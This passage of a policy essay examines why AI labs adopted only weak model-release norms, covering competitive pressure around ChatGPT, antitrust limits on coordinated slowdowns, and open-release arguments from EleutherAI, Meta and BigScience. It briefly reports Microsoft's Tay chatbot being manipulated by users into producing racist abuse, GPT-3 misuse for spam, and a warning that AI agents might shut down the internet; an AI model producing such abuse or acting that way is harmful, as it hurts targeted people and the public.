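The benefit to labs of all delaying their releases was hard to see. OpenAI had worried about people using GPT-3 for political influence operations. It stopped hundreds of people from misusing the model, but much of the misuse was of kinds it had not expected to be so common, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It concluded that deployment had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have. A company that believes this will see less value in every lab spending another six months on private testing.

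Until late 2022, holding back a model probably seemed to carry little commercial risk. Google gave consumers only limited access to its language model LaMDA. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) describes frustration among Google's engineers and the departure of leading researchers to found start-ups such as Character.AI. Losing them hurt Google, but no rival had turned a chatbot into a mass-market product until OpenAI released ChatGPT, which showed how much a cautious company could lose.

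ChatGPT also showed that going first could bring a large advantage, gaining more than a million users within five days. Users can help to improve a product as well as pay for it. Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, said that engagement rose by more than 30 per cent the first time he applied their feedback. But the advantage did not last. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, written for the chatbot's third anniversary, describes a lead that had changed hands many times. Askell and colleagues were right to doubt that being first is always an advantage, but companies in 2022 had to act on what they expected, and even a temporary lead can be valuable.

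Labs had little to lose collectively by releasing models without shared norms. Liang and colleagues argued for caution largely because future models might be much more dangerous, and their case did not depend on existing models posing severe risks. Companies feared bad publicity, but it fell mainly on whichever company released the offending system. In 2016, for example, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay less than a day after launch because users had got it to produce racist abuse.

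Harm to a company's own reputation works like the fine in the game. If it is large enough, the company will hold back without any norm, whatever its rivals do. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team, thought Google had been slow to release its tools because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. If Gebru was right, Google's caution before ChatGPT was self-interest rather than cooperation.

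### Groups that wanted open release

The game above assumes that both labs prefer mutual restraint to mutual release. That assumption probably does not fit EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience, which favoured broadly open release. Suppose lab A is the same company as before, but lab B is a research collective that thinks everyone benefits when anyone can study and use these models. Lab B would most like both labs to release and least like both to hold back.

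| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 1 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |
| **A releases** | A gets 4, B gets 2 | A gets 2, B gets 4 |

Each lab still releases whatever the other does. From the outside this looks the same as the first game, but mutual release is now B's favourite outcome. Askell and colleagues would not call this a collective action problem, because their definition requires both players to prefer mutual restraint to mutual release. B disagrees with the norm, rather than defecting from one it wanted others to follow.

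The fine of 1.5 no longer deters B, which now gets 2 more by releasing than by holding back. It would still deter A, which would then hold back alone and get 1 instead of 2, so A would have good reason to oppose it. A fine above 2 would stop both labs, but it would leave B with 1 instead of 4. That might be justified if open release is dangerous enough to the public, but nobody could persuade B that the fine was mutually beneficial. Building trust would not help either, since B would be disappointed to learn that A planned to hold back. With many labs, one group like B might be enough to undo everyone else's restraint.

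Liang and colleagues seem to have considered both problems, since they cited the collective action argument but did not expect developers to reach a consensus. A board could have helped with disagreement by giving the two sides a place to argue about particular cases, but it could not have assumed that they already wanted the same thing.

Meta does not fit neatly into either game. It favoured open release for research models but was careful with BlenderBot, a chatbot it released three months before ChatGPT. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe", and blamed excessive caution about content. A company could reject a norm against publishing weights and still feel competitive pressure over its consumer products.

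### Why API sellers kept their weights

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API. Publishing the model's weights would have let customers run it themselves and let rivals sell the same service, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold them whatever anyone else did. It may also have been worried about misuse, but its restraint is not good evidence that a norm could overcome competition, because competition and caution both favoured withholding the weights.

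OpenAI noticed that safety and profit often went together. In March 2022 it reported that customers overwhelmingly preferred its InstructGPT models, which had come out of long-term safety research, to the original GPT-3. Rate limits on the API, which OpenAI had introduced to curb spam, also helped customers control their spending. But OpenAI warned that safety and profit would sometimes conflict, because more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate and a company that waited would give up immediate profits.

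Competition gave companies that sold API access a reason to launch products sooner, but no reason to publish weights. The proposals did little about the timing of product launches. The Stanford plan excluded it, and the joint best practices left it to each company.

### Did competition change any release decisions?

The best-documented case is ChatGPT. Kevin Roose reported in a New York Times column (reprinted in Picciano, *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*, 2023) that OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-4, in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. In mid-November 2022, however, an executive told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks, using an older model. According to people with knowledge of the company, some executives worried that rivals might upstage OpenAI by releasing their own chatbots first, and also thought that user feedback would help improve GPT-4.

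Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) later identified the rival as Anthropic. Four people said OpenAI had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, immediately told employees to speed up a competing product. The full story, carried by Inside Retail, adds that OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching their chat assistant in March 2023. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so fear of a rival seems to have brought the launch forward by three or four months.

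Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, but they agree on the main point, and Roose published his just two months after the launch. Neither shows that OpenAI skipped a safety test. ChatGPT ran on an updated version of GPT-3, and OpenAI did not release the more capable GPT-4 until March 2023.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of deploying it, according to the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

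Rumours about Claude apparently hurried OpenAI, whatever Anthropic intended. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI in late 2020, and many OpenAI employees had taken their departure as a rebuke, so the two companies were unlikely to give each other the benefit of the doubt. According to Reuters, Anthropic spent about three years catching up before an update to its coding tool put OpenAI on the defensive in late 2025. Nobody can say how much of that delay came from holding Claude back, but Anthropic survived it.

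More direct evidence shows that ChatGPT put pressure on safety reviews at other companies. Google declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its process for assessing and reducing potential harms, according to a New York Times report cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Meta employees circulated memos urging the company to approve AI projects faster. Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, called the competition "a race to the bottom" in the institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*.

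ChatGPT was released after all four proposals had appeared, so fear of it cannot explain why a conference in 2020 or a white paper in 2021 asked for so little. There is also little evidence that competition changed any particular release before the autumn of 2022. When OpenAI ended the waiting list for its API, for example, it said that it had become more confident of detecting misuse. Companies rarely announce that they are rushing, so this is only weak evidence that competition had no effect. Still, competition better explains why nobody strengthened the norms after November 2022 than why they were weak to begin with.

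### The employees' statement of July 2026

Employees of leading AI companies have since described the problem in almost the same terms as Askell and colleagues. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the number soon rose to 1,171. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

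ABC13's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstates the request in its headline. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but they did not ask for an immediate one.

In the statement, senior people at rival companies publicly agreed that they might all need to slow down together, which is some of the evidence that Askell and colleagues lacked in 2019. In their paper that year, they had recommended making such shared concerns common knowledge, so that each company would know the others had them too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave almost exactly this reason for signing. He also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved.

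The statement is much weaker evidence about 2020–2022. The signatories were worried about AI systems automating AI research, which is a very different matter from whether to publish the weights of a model like GPT-3, and they were writing more than three years into the race that followed ChatGPT. Blaming competition is also convenient for the people who run these companies, because it makes their choices look forced. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". That may be true of stopping altogether, but Anthropic unilaterally delayed Claude's release in 2022.

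## Whether antitrust law stood in the way

If each lab was afraid to hold back alone, the obvious remedy was an agreement to hold back together, but that might have been illegal. Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, restricts agreements between rival companies because agreements to compete less usually harm customers. Companies may therefore have kept release norms weak, or avoided discussing stronger ones, for fear of breaking the law.

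### What rivals may not agree

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts apply it in two ways, as Felstead explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, such as agreements between rivals to fix prices or divide up a market. For these, a plaintiff need only prove that the rivals agreed, and the court does not consider their reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

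Agreements to limit output normally fall under the per se rule. If all the bakeries in a town agree to bake half as much bread, the price of bread rises, even if the bakers never discuss prices. A court could view an agreement to stop developing and releasing AI models the same way, according to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026).

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so a company that decides on its own to delay a model does not breach it. OpenAI was therefore free to spread its release of GPT-2 over nine months.

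Good motives offer limited protection under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics rule that barred its members from bidding against each other on price. When the US government challenged the rule, the society argued that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better results, and the engineers could not exempt themselves from the Act by arguing that competition was too dangerous in their profession.

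Under the ruling, companies can still argue that a shared safety test improves their products or helps customers compare them, because those are benefits to competition. They are unlikely to succeed if they argue that they must compete less because competition makes them careless, which is roughly the game-theoretic case for cooperation between labs. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. The point about outsiders seems weak, because a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer.

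European law has a similar prohibition, with a formal exemption. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined how these rules would apply to fourteen kinds of cooperation between AI companies. Shin-Shin Hua was a competition lawyer, and Haydn Belfield worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. An informal understanding is enough to breach it, even if the companies never carry it out. Some agreements, known as restrictions "by object", are so plainly harmful that the authorities need not prove any effect on the market. Hua and Belfield's examples include limiting output and paying a competitor to delay a launch. For other agreements, the authorities must consider the likely effects.

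Companies can still save an agreement under Article 101(3) if they prove four things:

- The agreement brings a real benefit, such as a better product or technical progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of that benefit.
- The restrictions are indispensable to achieving it.
- The agreement does not let the companies eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

Hua and Belfield compare this exemption to the American rule of reason. Companies can claim it even for a restriction by object, though they will find that very difficult in practice. Safety can count as a benefit. In 1994 the European Commission allowed a joint venture between the glassmakers Asahi and Saint-Gobain, partly because their new car glass would make driving safer. But companies have to support such a claim with evidence, and the crimes prevented by withholding a language model are harder to measure than the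 safety of car glass.

The European Commission can fine a company that breaks competition law up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, including an American company with customers in the EU. Private claims can cost even more. After the Commission ruled against Mastercard without imposing a fine, the company faced a British claim for £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers. In the United States, successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

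### Exchanging information and setting standards

The fourteen kinds of cooperation range from rewards for people who find safety problems to OpenAI's 2018 promise to help a safety-conscious rival. Of these, exchanging information and setting standards most resemble the release norms of 2020–2022.

Companies compete harder when they don't know each other's plans. If lab A learns when lab B will launch its next model and what that model can do, A can adjust its own launch without a formal agreement. Hua and Belfield therefore see the most antitrust risk in exchanging information that is confidential, recent and specific to one company, especially if the companies involved together have more than about 10 per cent of the market. Useful safety monitoring tends to require information with all three features, because an industry average from three years ago would not reveal whether a particular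 lab was cutting corners.

Safety inspections of each other's models by rival labs might bring a real benefit, but the labs would struggle to show that sharing secrets with competitors was indispensable, because an independent research institute could probably do the inspecting instead. Hua and Belfield recommend such an institute, or a body like the Partnership on AI, provided that it does not pass confidential information from one lab to another. An intermediary can also break the law. A European court held the Swiss consultancy AC-Treuhand responsible for its part in a cartel in organic peroxides, although it did not make or sell them.

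Warning competitors about a forthcoming model could carry more antitrust risk than an inspection. After releasing GPT-2, OpenAI had encouraged labs to experiment with ways of communicating, because the effect of publishing one model often depends on what other labs publish. But a lab that tells rivals about a forthcoming model reveals its plans and gives them all a chance to agree on a delay. Hua and Belfield suggest that labs instead send the material to a standards body, which would review it against objective criteria it had set in advance. No such criteria existed for releasing foundation models, so labs could not yet use this safer option.

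Competition authorities usually regard standards as good for competition. Under European law, a standard is generally safe if companies are free to depart from it, all competitors can help write it, the procedure is open, and everyone can use the result on fair terms. Hua and Belfield applied these conditions to the Partnership on AI, which was then working on its publication norms. They expected even its voluntary standards to affect the market because its members were large and important. The Partnership published its standards and consulted the public, but it had no formal vote, and it was unclear what it did with the responses. As a remedy, they proposed that the Partnership publish a clear guide to its procedure.

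Hua and Belfield thought that voluntary guidance on publication and release would not usually break the law. A conference's own policy, such as the NeurIPS impact statement, would probably fall outside Article 101 because the conference adopts it alone. But if rival companies agreed to withhold certain models or research, the authorities could treat the agreement as a limit on output. Powerful companies might also shape the rules to hinder new competitors. Companies could reduce these risks by choosing the least restrictive measure that works, such as removing dangerous details from a paper or sharing it only with a trusted group.

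### Test results, an advisory board and a six-month delay

In 2022, the leading labs could have considered an agreement to share the results of their safety tests, to join an advisory review board like the one Stanford proposed, or to wait six months before releasing any finished model. The principles in Felstead and in Hua and Belfield suggest the following answers on whether antitrust law would have allowed each agreement, although a court would look closely at the details.

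| Agreement | United States | European Union | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety test results | Probably the rule of reason | Depends on how much the results reveal about future products | Have an independent body collect the results and publish summaries |
| Joining an advisory review board | Low risk if each developer makes its own decision | Low risk if the procedure is open and fair | Keep rivals away from confidential plans |
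| Delaying all releases by six months | Possibly illegal per se | Possibly a restriction by object, and hard to exempt | Ask the legislature to require the delay |

A competitor learns little from test results for a model already on sale, because it can run its own tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's publicly released models. Felstead suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. That is possible, but both companies also had trade secrets to protect, which would explain the choice just as well.

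If the Stanford board had worked, more researchers would have been able to use the models, which is the opposite of restricting output. Its industry members would have posed the main antitrust risk. One of them might have learned about a rival lab's unreleased model, or voted to recommend a delay that suited their own employer. Excluding members from cases involving a competitor's model would have removed most of this risk.

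The six-month delay is much harder to defend. Customers would have to wait for better products because the sellers had agreed to delay them. The labs would reply that they needed the time for safety, but they would have to explain why their argument was better than the engineers'. In Europe they would also have trouble showing that a fixed delay was indispensable, since it would hold up a harmless model for as long as a dangerous one.

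A delay that depends on a failed safety test would fit the risk better. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer pauses work on a model that has shown dangerous capabilities and other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. They resume when the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves:

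- If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one lab's failed test still holds up another lab's product.
- If the labs sign a formal agreement with each other, a court may treat it as an illegal restriction on output.

Felstead points out that commitments, verification and penalties for defecting would make a pause more effective, but would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. A binding release norm needs much the same features, so a private agreement carries more antitrust risk the more binding it is. Legislation avoids this problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring with each other.

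### Was anyone deterred in 2020–2022?

The four proposals carried little legal risk because NeurIPS set its own rules and the other three were only advisory. None resembled a pact to delay releases.

The joint statement that OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs issued in June 2022 is the best evidence that antitrust law did not rule out all cooperation between rivals. The three companies sold competing products, and no regulator is known to have objected. But the statement left each company to decide when to release its models, so it does not show that they would have felt equally free to agree on a waiting period.

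Antitrust law could have had its effect earlier, while the norms were being drafted, by persuading people to leave out binding terms. In spring 2021, Hua and Belfield recommended voluntary guidance as a lower-risk alternative to a norm requiring companies to withhold research. If company lawyers gave similar advice, the resulting documents would have looked much like those that appeared.

Hua and Belfield do not show that antitrust law stood in the way. They wrote that legal uncertainty "could dissuade" companies from cooperating, but said they were not studying how likely companies were to cooperate. They described the conflict between AI cooperation and competition law as underexplored, which suggests that it had not been prominent in discussions of AI governance. They thought companies were unlikely to adopt norms requiring them to withhold dangerous research, but only because such norms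 were "more radical".

People who worked on the proposals gave reasons other than antitrust law for avoiding compulsion, such as the need to attract developers and to keep authors candid about risks. OpenAI complained about poor communication between labs, having been largely unable to find out how far others had got in replicating GPT-2. But in the passage that Hua and Belfield quote, it attributed this to the custom of keeping unpublished research private, which it considered legitimate. It mentioned non-disclosure agreements there, but not antitrust law.

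The companies' silence about antitrust is only weak evidence that it did not stand in the way. Legal advice is confidential, and a company whose lawyers had vetoed a stronger agreement would have had little reason to announce it.

Still, companies worried about antitrust law could seek guidance and some legal protection. Between 2020 and 2022, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) still had guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for agreements that were unlikely to harm competition. Companies could also ask the Justice Department for its view of a proposed agreement, through a process called a business review. For joint research, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act guaranteed the rule of reason and could limit damages to actual losses, although it excluded agreements to restrict output. In March 2026 Felstead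 recommended that labs try business reviews, and mentioned no earlier request about AI safety. The apparent lack of requests suggests that antitrust law was not the main obstacle to a release norm in 2022.

A company that dislikes a norm can also use antitrust law as an excuse for refusing it, whether or not its lawyers are worried. This tactic is plausible, but it requires the company to tell somebody that the law is the problem. In Felstead's example of a company raising the issue, which is recent, Anthropic asked for clearer antitrust rules on safety standards. That request is not evidence that companies were making excuses, or were sincerely afraid, four years earlier.

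Antitrust law also does not explain why developers did not bind themselves individually. A lab could have publicly promised, without consulting rivals, that an outside evaluator would test every model before release and that the results would be published. Hua and Belfield recommended acting alone as one way to avoid competition law. Competition put a lab that held back alone at a disadvantage. Antitrust law made it riskier for labs to agree to hold back together, so it may have reinforced the effect of competition. There is no good evidence that it did more than that in 2020–2022.

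### The dispute since 2024

Companies have had more reason to worry about antitrust law since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines, including the official safety zones. The agencies believed the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had evolved. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chair, voted against the withdrawal. The safety zones were still in effect when all four release proposals appeared.

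In early 2026 the two agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance. Felstead reports that several submissions asked them to protect safety work by AI labs. That July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still revising their guidelines. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discussed a proposed bill intended to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security.

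The dispute became much more public on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together. Amodei warned that in as little as six months, AI agents might be able to shut down the internet. He wanted the government to mediate talks between the labs, or at least permit them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

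Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals the same day, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But Altman said OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work.

Three days later Ferguson gave the first public sign of the administration's attitude, though he said he was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. He objected to companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought they were seeking barriers to new competitors, and that asking for an exemption as well should make everyone "deeply suspicious". Ferguson had wanted to keep the old guidelines in 2024,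 so he evidently did not oppose all official guidance on cooperation.

On 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed, largely through the public exchange of 12 September, to slow AI development, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. The Associated Press notes that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption.

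The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, which may be difficult. Several executives can say that slowing down is a good idea without promising each other to do it, and no timetable appears in the published accounts of their exchange. Even so, companies had reason to fear being sued, since the lawsuit came only six days after the essay. Felstead had warned in June that a lab's lawyers would worry about years of litigation even if the lab might eventually win.

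The situation in June 2022 was very different. The companies behind the joint best practices had not proposed delaying better models, and ChatGPT, with its paying subscribers, did not yet exist.

Companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to the legal news service Law360 (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In his essay, Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for conversations. President Donald Trump also rejected the calls for regulation.

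Whether antitrust law is an excuse depends partly on what the labs want to do together. If they only want to discuss safety tests, they can probably do much of this without a waiver. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate implies. If they want to agree on how fast to develop AI, the legal obstacle is real. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Altman's willingness to start without one partly supports their view, but the subscribers' lawsuit suggests that the legal risk was not invented.

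Enforcers have not ruled out safety cooperation. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official said they needed to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether these were a problem. According to the headline, the EU's antitrust chief saw competition as reducing AI's dangers, whereas the labs' argument for a slowdown treats it as one of their causes.

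Antitrust experts were also wary of an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities needed special protection. Most of those who replied opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies, such as prompt business reviews. One warned that industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that agencies or courts could weigh safety against competition at all.

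The second expert preferred guidance to an exemption partly because agencies can change or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can amend a statute. That also makes guidance less reliable for a company considering a long-term agreement, as the withdrawal of the 2000 guidelines showed. As of early December 2026, the agencies did not appear to have replaced those guidelines, and no court appeared to have ruled on the subscribers' claims.

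## The open-science case against restricting release

Even a lawful agreement to withhold models would have needed developers who wanted to withhold them, and several of the most active ones did not. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience each gave outsiders the weights of large language models and explained in writing why they thought this was the responsible choice. EleutherAI had formed on a chat server in July 2020 to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. Meta announced OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size, in May 2022, and BigScience released BLOOM two months later.

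All three were defending an established custom. Machine-learning researchers had strong norms of sharing data, models and papers freely, according to *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), by Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone. Sharing spread the benefits of research and let others criticise it and build on it. However, Whittlestone and Ovadya pointed out in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019) that few laboratories always published everything needed to run their systems, often for practical or commercial reasons.

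Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that some people valued openness for its own sake and would oppose any restriction on principle. They suspected, however, that most of the disagreement came from three kinds of belief: how dangerous the research was, whether restricting it would work, and whether much more dangerous systems were coming soon. Evidence can change beliefs like these, so the developers' reasons are worth testing one by one. They made four main claims:

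- Outside researchers need a model's weights to find and fix its faults.
- Results that others cannot reproduce are not science.
- Restricting release does not stop capable people from misusing the technology.
- Wide access helps languages and groups that large companies neglect.

### Finding and fixing faults

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* defends release mainly on safety grounds. The collective took seriously the possibility that the first transformative AI would be a scaled-up version of existing language models. GPT-3 had been around for a while without causing a catastrophe, so models of its size seemed safe enough to study, and researchers could learn from them before more dangerous ones arrived. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, requires access to the weights. Small models are not always enough for this work, because some abilities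 appear only in large ones.

Meta's reasoning was similar. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) argued that unless others had direct access to such models, only organisations rich enough to have them could work on detecting and reducing their harms.

Finding a fault in a published model does not fix the copies that people have already downloaded. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, noticed that AI researchers were borrowing arguments for openness from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often does help. A software company can usually patch a flaw within weeks, and the patch fixes it completely and often installs itself. A developer that has published a model's weights can offer a better version, but users don't have to switch to it.

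OPT-175B had known faults when Meta released it. Zhang, Roller and colleagues found in Meta's technical report, *OPT* (2022), that the model produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. They did not try to fix this because their aim was to replicate GPT-3, and they called the technology "premature for commercial deployment". Even people committed to open models were worried. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which was then leading BigScience, warned that people could use OPT-175B to generate harmful content, according to Slator's *BLOOM AI Language Model*.

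Outsiders can also find many faults without the weights. For example, anyone can test a model for racist stereotypes through an API. EleutherAI was right that deeper work requires the weights. Liang and colleagues wanted more control over release, but they agreed that weights allow research that an API does not, such as developing new fine-tuning methods or further training a model for a particular purpose. They also pointed out that a developer could keep the weights on its own computers and let researchers work on them there. The need for safety research is therefore a good reason to give many researchers access to weights, but a much weaker reason to let everybody download them.

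### Reproducing results

BigScience's ethical charter committed the project to making its experiments and conclusions reproducible. When Zhang and colleagues compared their own model, OPT-175B, with GPT-3, they could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's API. They could not reproduce OpenAI's published results on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension test. On a test of recognising hate speech, OPT-175B outscored GPT-3 by 0.667 to 0.628 when neither had seen any examples. They suspected that this was partly because OpenAI had added safety controls to the API that were not in the original model. Outsiders could not check this, so they could not be sure they were testing the model described in OpenAI's paper.

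Releasing the weights alone would not have cleared all this up. Zhang and colleagues thought the MultiRC discrepancy came from a difference in how the two teams ran the test, which OpenAI could have resolved by publishing its testing code. Repeating the training requires even more information. Meta's team released its code and a logbook of the training run, in which hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months. Published papers generally leave out such details.

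A company could also meet much of the need by keeping a fixed, documented version of each model available through its API, but researchers would then depend on the company whose claims they were checking. It could retire the version or cut off a critic, whereas it could not change or withdraw weights that researchers had already downloaded.

Zhang and colleagues also argued that withholding weights adds to carbon emissions, because other laboratories have to train similar models themselves. They estimated that training OPT-175B emitted the equivalent of 75 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with 500 tons for GPT-3, though OPT's total roughly doubled once they counted smaller models, trial runs and downtime. By this reasoning, most of OPT's emissions would have been unnecessary if OpenAI had shared GPT-3.

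### Stopping misuse

EleutherAI believed that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because it showed how simple such a model was to build for anyone with enough money. EleutherAI also expected the most dangerous 1 per cent of bad actors to cause more than 99 per cent of the harm, and thought that trying to keep the technology from them was futile. It compared language models to Photoshop, which society had not banned to deal with faked photographs, and added that troll farms were already cheap.

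Whether restricting release prevents harm depends on who would cause it. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publication gives the most help to people who are capable enough to use a technology but could not have developed it themselves. The hundreds of people whom OpenAI had stopped from misusing GPT-3 probably fit this description, and OpenAI could stop them because they relied on its servers.

EleutherAI could reply that spammers do little harm compared with a hostile government. If the top 1 per cent cause 99 per cent of the damage and restrictions cannot stop them, stopping everyone else prevents at most 1 per cent of the damage. If people in the middle cause a third of the damage, restrictions might prevent up to a third. EleutherAI offered its figures as a belief and gave no data for them.

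Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, also doubted that the group's choices mattered much. He told VentureBeat, in *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, that cheap, convincing digital content was an inevitable trend, whether or not his group released a model. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected this kind of reasoning because every developer can use it. They thought researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

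That is a sensible way to choose a rule, but it doesn't settle what a developer should do while others aren't following one. EleutherAI listed six comparable projects, including some in China and South Korea, but building a model is different from publishing it. As late as May 2022, Zhang and colleagues described the existing models above 100 billion parameters as closed, available only within the organisations that developed them or through paid APIs. Rich organisations could get the technology regardless, as EleutherAI said, but a spammer could not simply download it.

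### Languages and groups that companies neglect

The BigScience project was especially concerned about who got to build and examine these models. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues objected in *BigScience* (2022) that developers trained most of the models privately, with no oversight from the wider research community or the people the technology was most likely to hurt. *BLOOM* (2024), the project's main paper, added that most were trained primarily on English.

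BLOOM covered 46 natural languages. For almost all of them it was the first model with more than 100 billion parameters, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022).

Including a language in the training data did not guarantee that the model would be good at it. English made up about 30 per cent of the data, according to the paper's breakdown. The 22 languages it classes as African made up only about 0.03 per cent, and more than half of that was Swahili. Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and its neighbours, had 170 kilobytes, about as much text as a novella. Users also needed expensive hardware. Hugging Face suggested eight A100 data-centre chips and offered a hosted API for people without them, as a company with a closed model could also do.

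Akiki and colleagues warned against "helicopter research", in which a few institutions develop resources for other people's languages while keeping all the control. BigScience tried to avoid this by approaching national libraries, universities and grassroots groups while its plans were still open to change. Its best answer to the objection is that anyone with the weights can train the model further. A university in Malawi could fine-tune BLOOM on more Chitumbuka text without persuading an American company that the work was worthwhile, though it would still have to find the text and the chips.

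### What researchers told the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI heard from a wide range of researchers while preparing its 2021 white paper. Some thought that the consequences of their work were not their responsibility and that they should concentrate on scientific progress. Others felt responsible but did not know what to do about it. Many more agreed that AI should benefit people but disagreed strongly about how to weigh open inquiry against possible harm.

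The Partnership disagreed with the first group, arguing that society funds AI research because of its expected effects, so researchers cannot disclaim responsibility for those effects. In a survey that Solaiman cites, about half of the researchers working on language thought that developers were ethically responsible for the misuse of systems they had released publicly.

The Partnership also worried about pushing too hard. Many researchers had already been frustrated by bureaucratic review boards, and they might come to resent the new reviews as box-ticking if these were slow, opaque or easy to satisfy with empty phrases. Such reviews could also widen the rift between people with different views of their responsibilities and make better rules harder to introduce later.

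The white paper's position on openness was fairly close to EleutherAI's. It said the responsible course for most research was to publish as widely as possible. It reserved measures such as redaction and staged release for rare cases, so a researcher could accept all six of its recommendations and still publish nearly everything.

### Openness with conditions

The open developers did not reject norms altogether. They attached different conditions to their releases:

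| Model | Who could get the weights | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's GPT-J | Anyone | No vetting of users |
| Meta's smaller OPT models | Anyone | Non-commercial use |
| Meta's OPT-175B | Researchers whom Meta approved | Non-commercial use |
| BigScience's BLOOM | Anyone who accepted the licence | No use for purposes that the licence banned |

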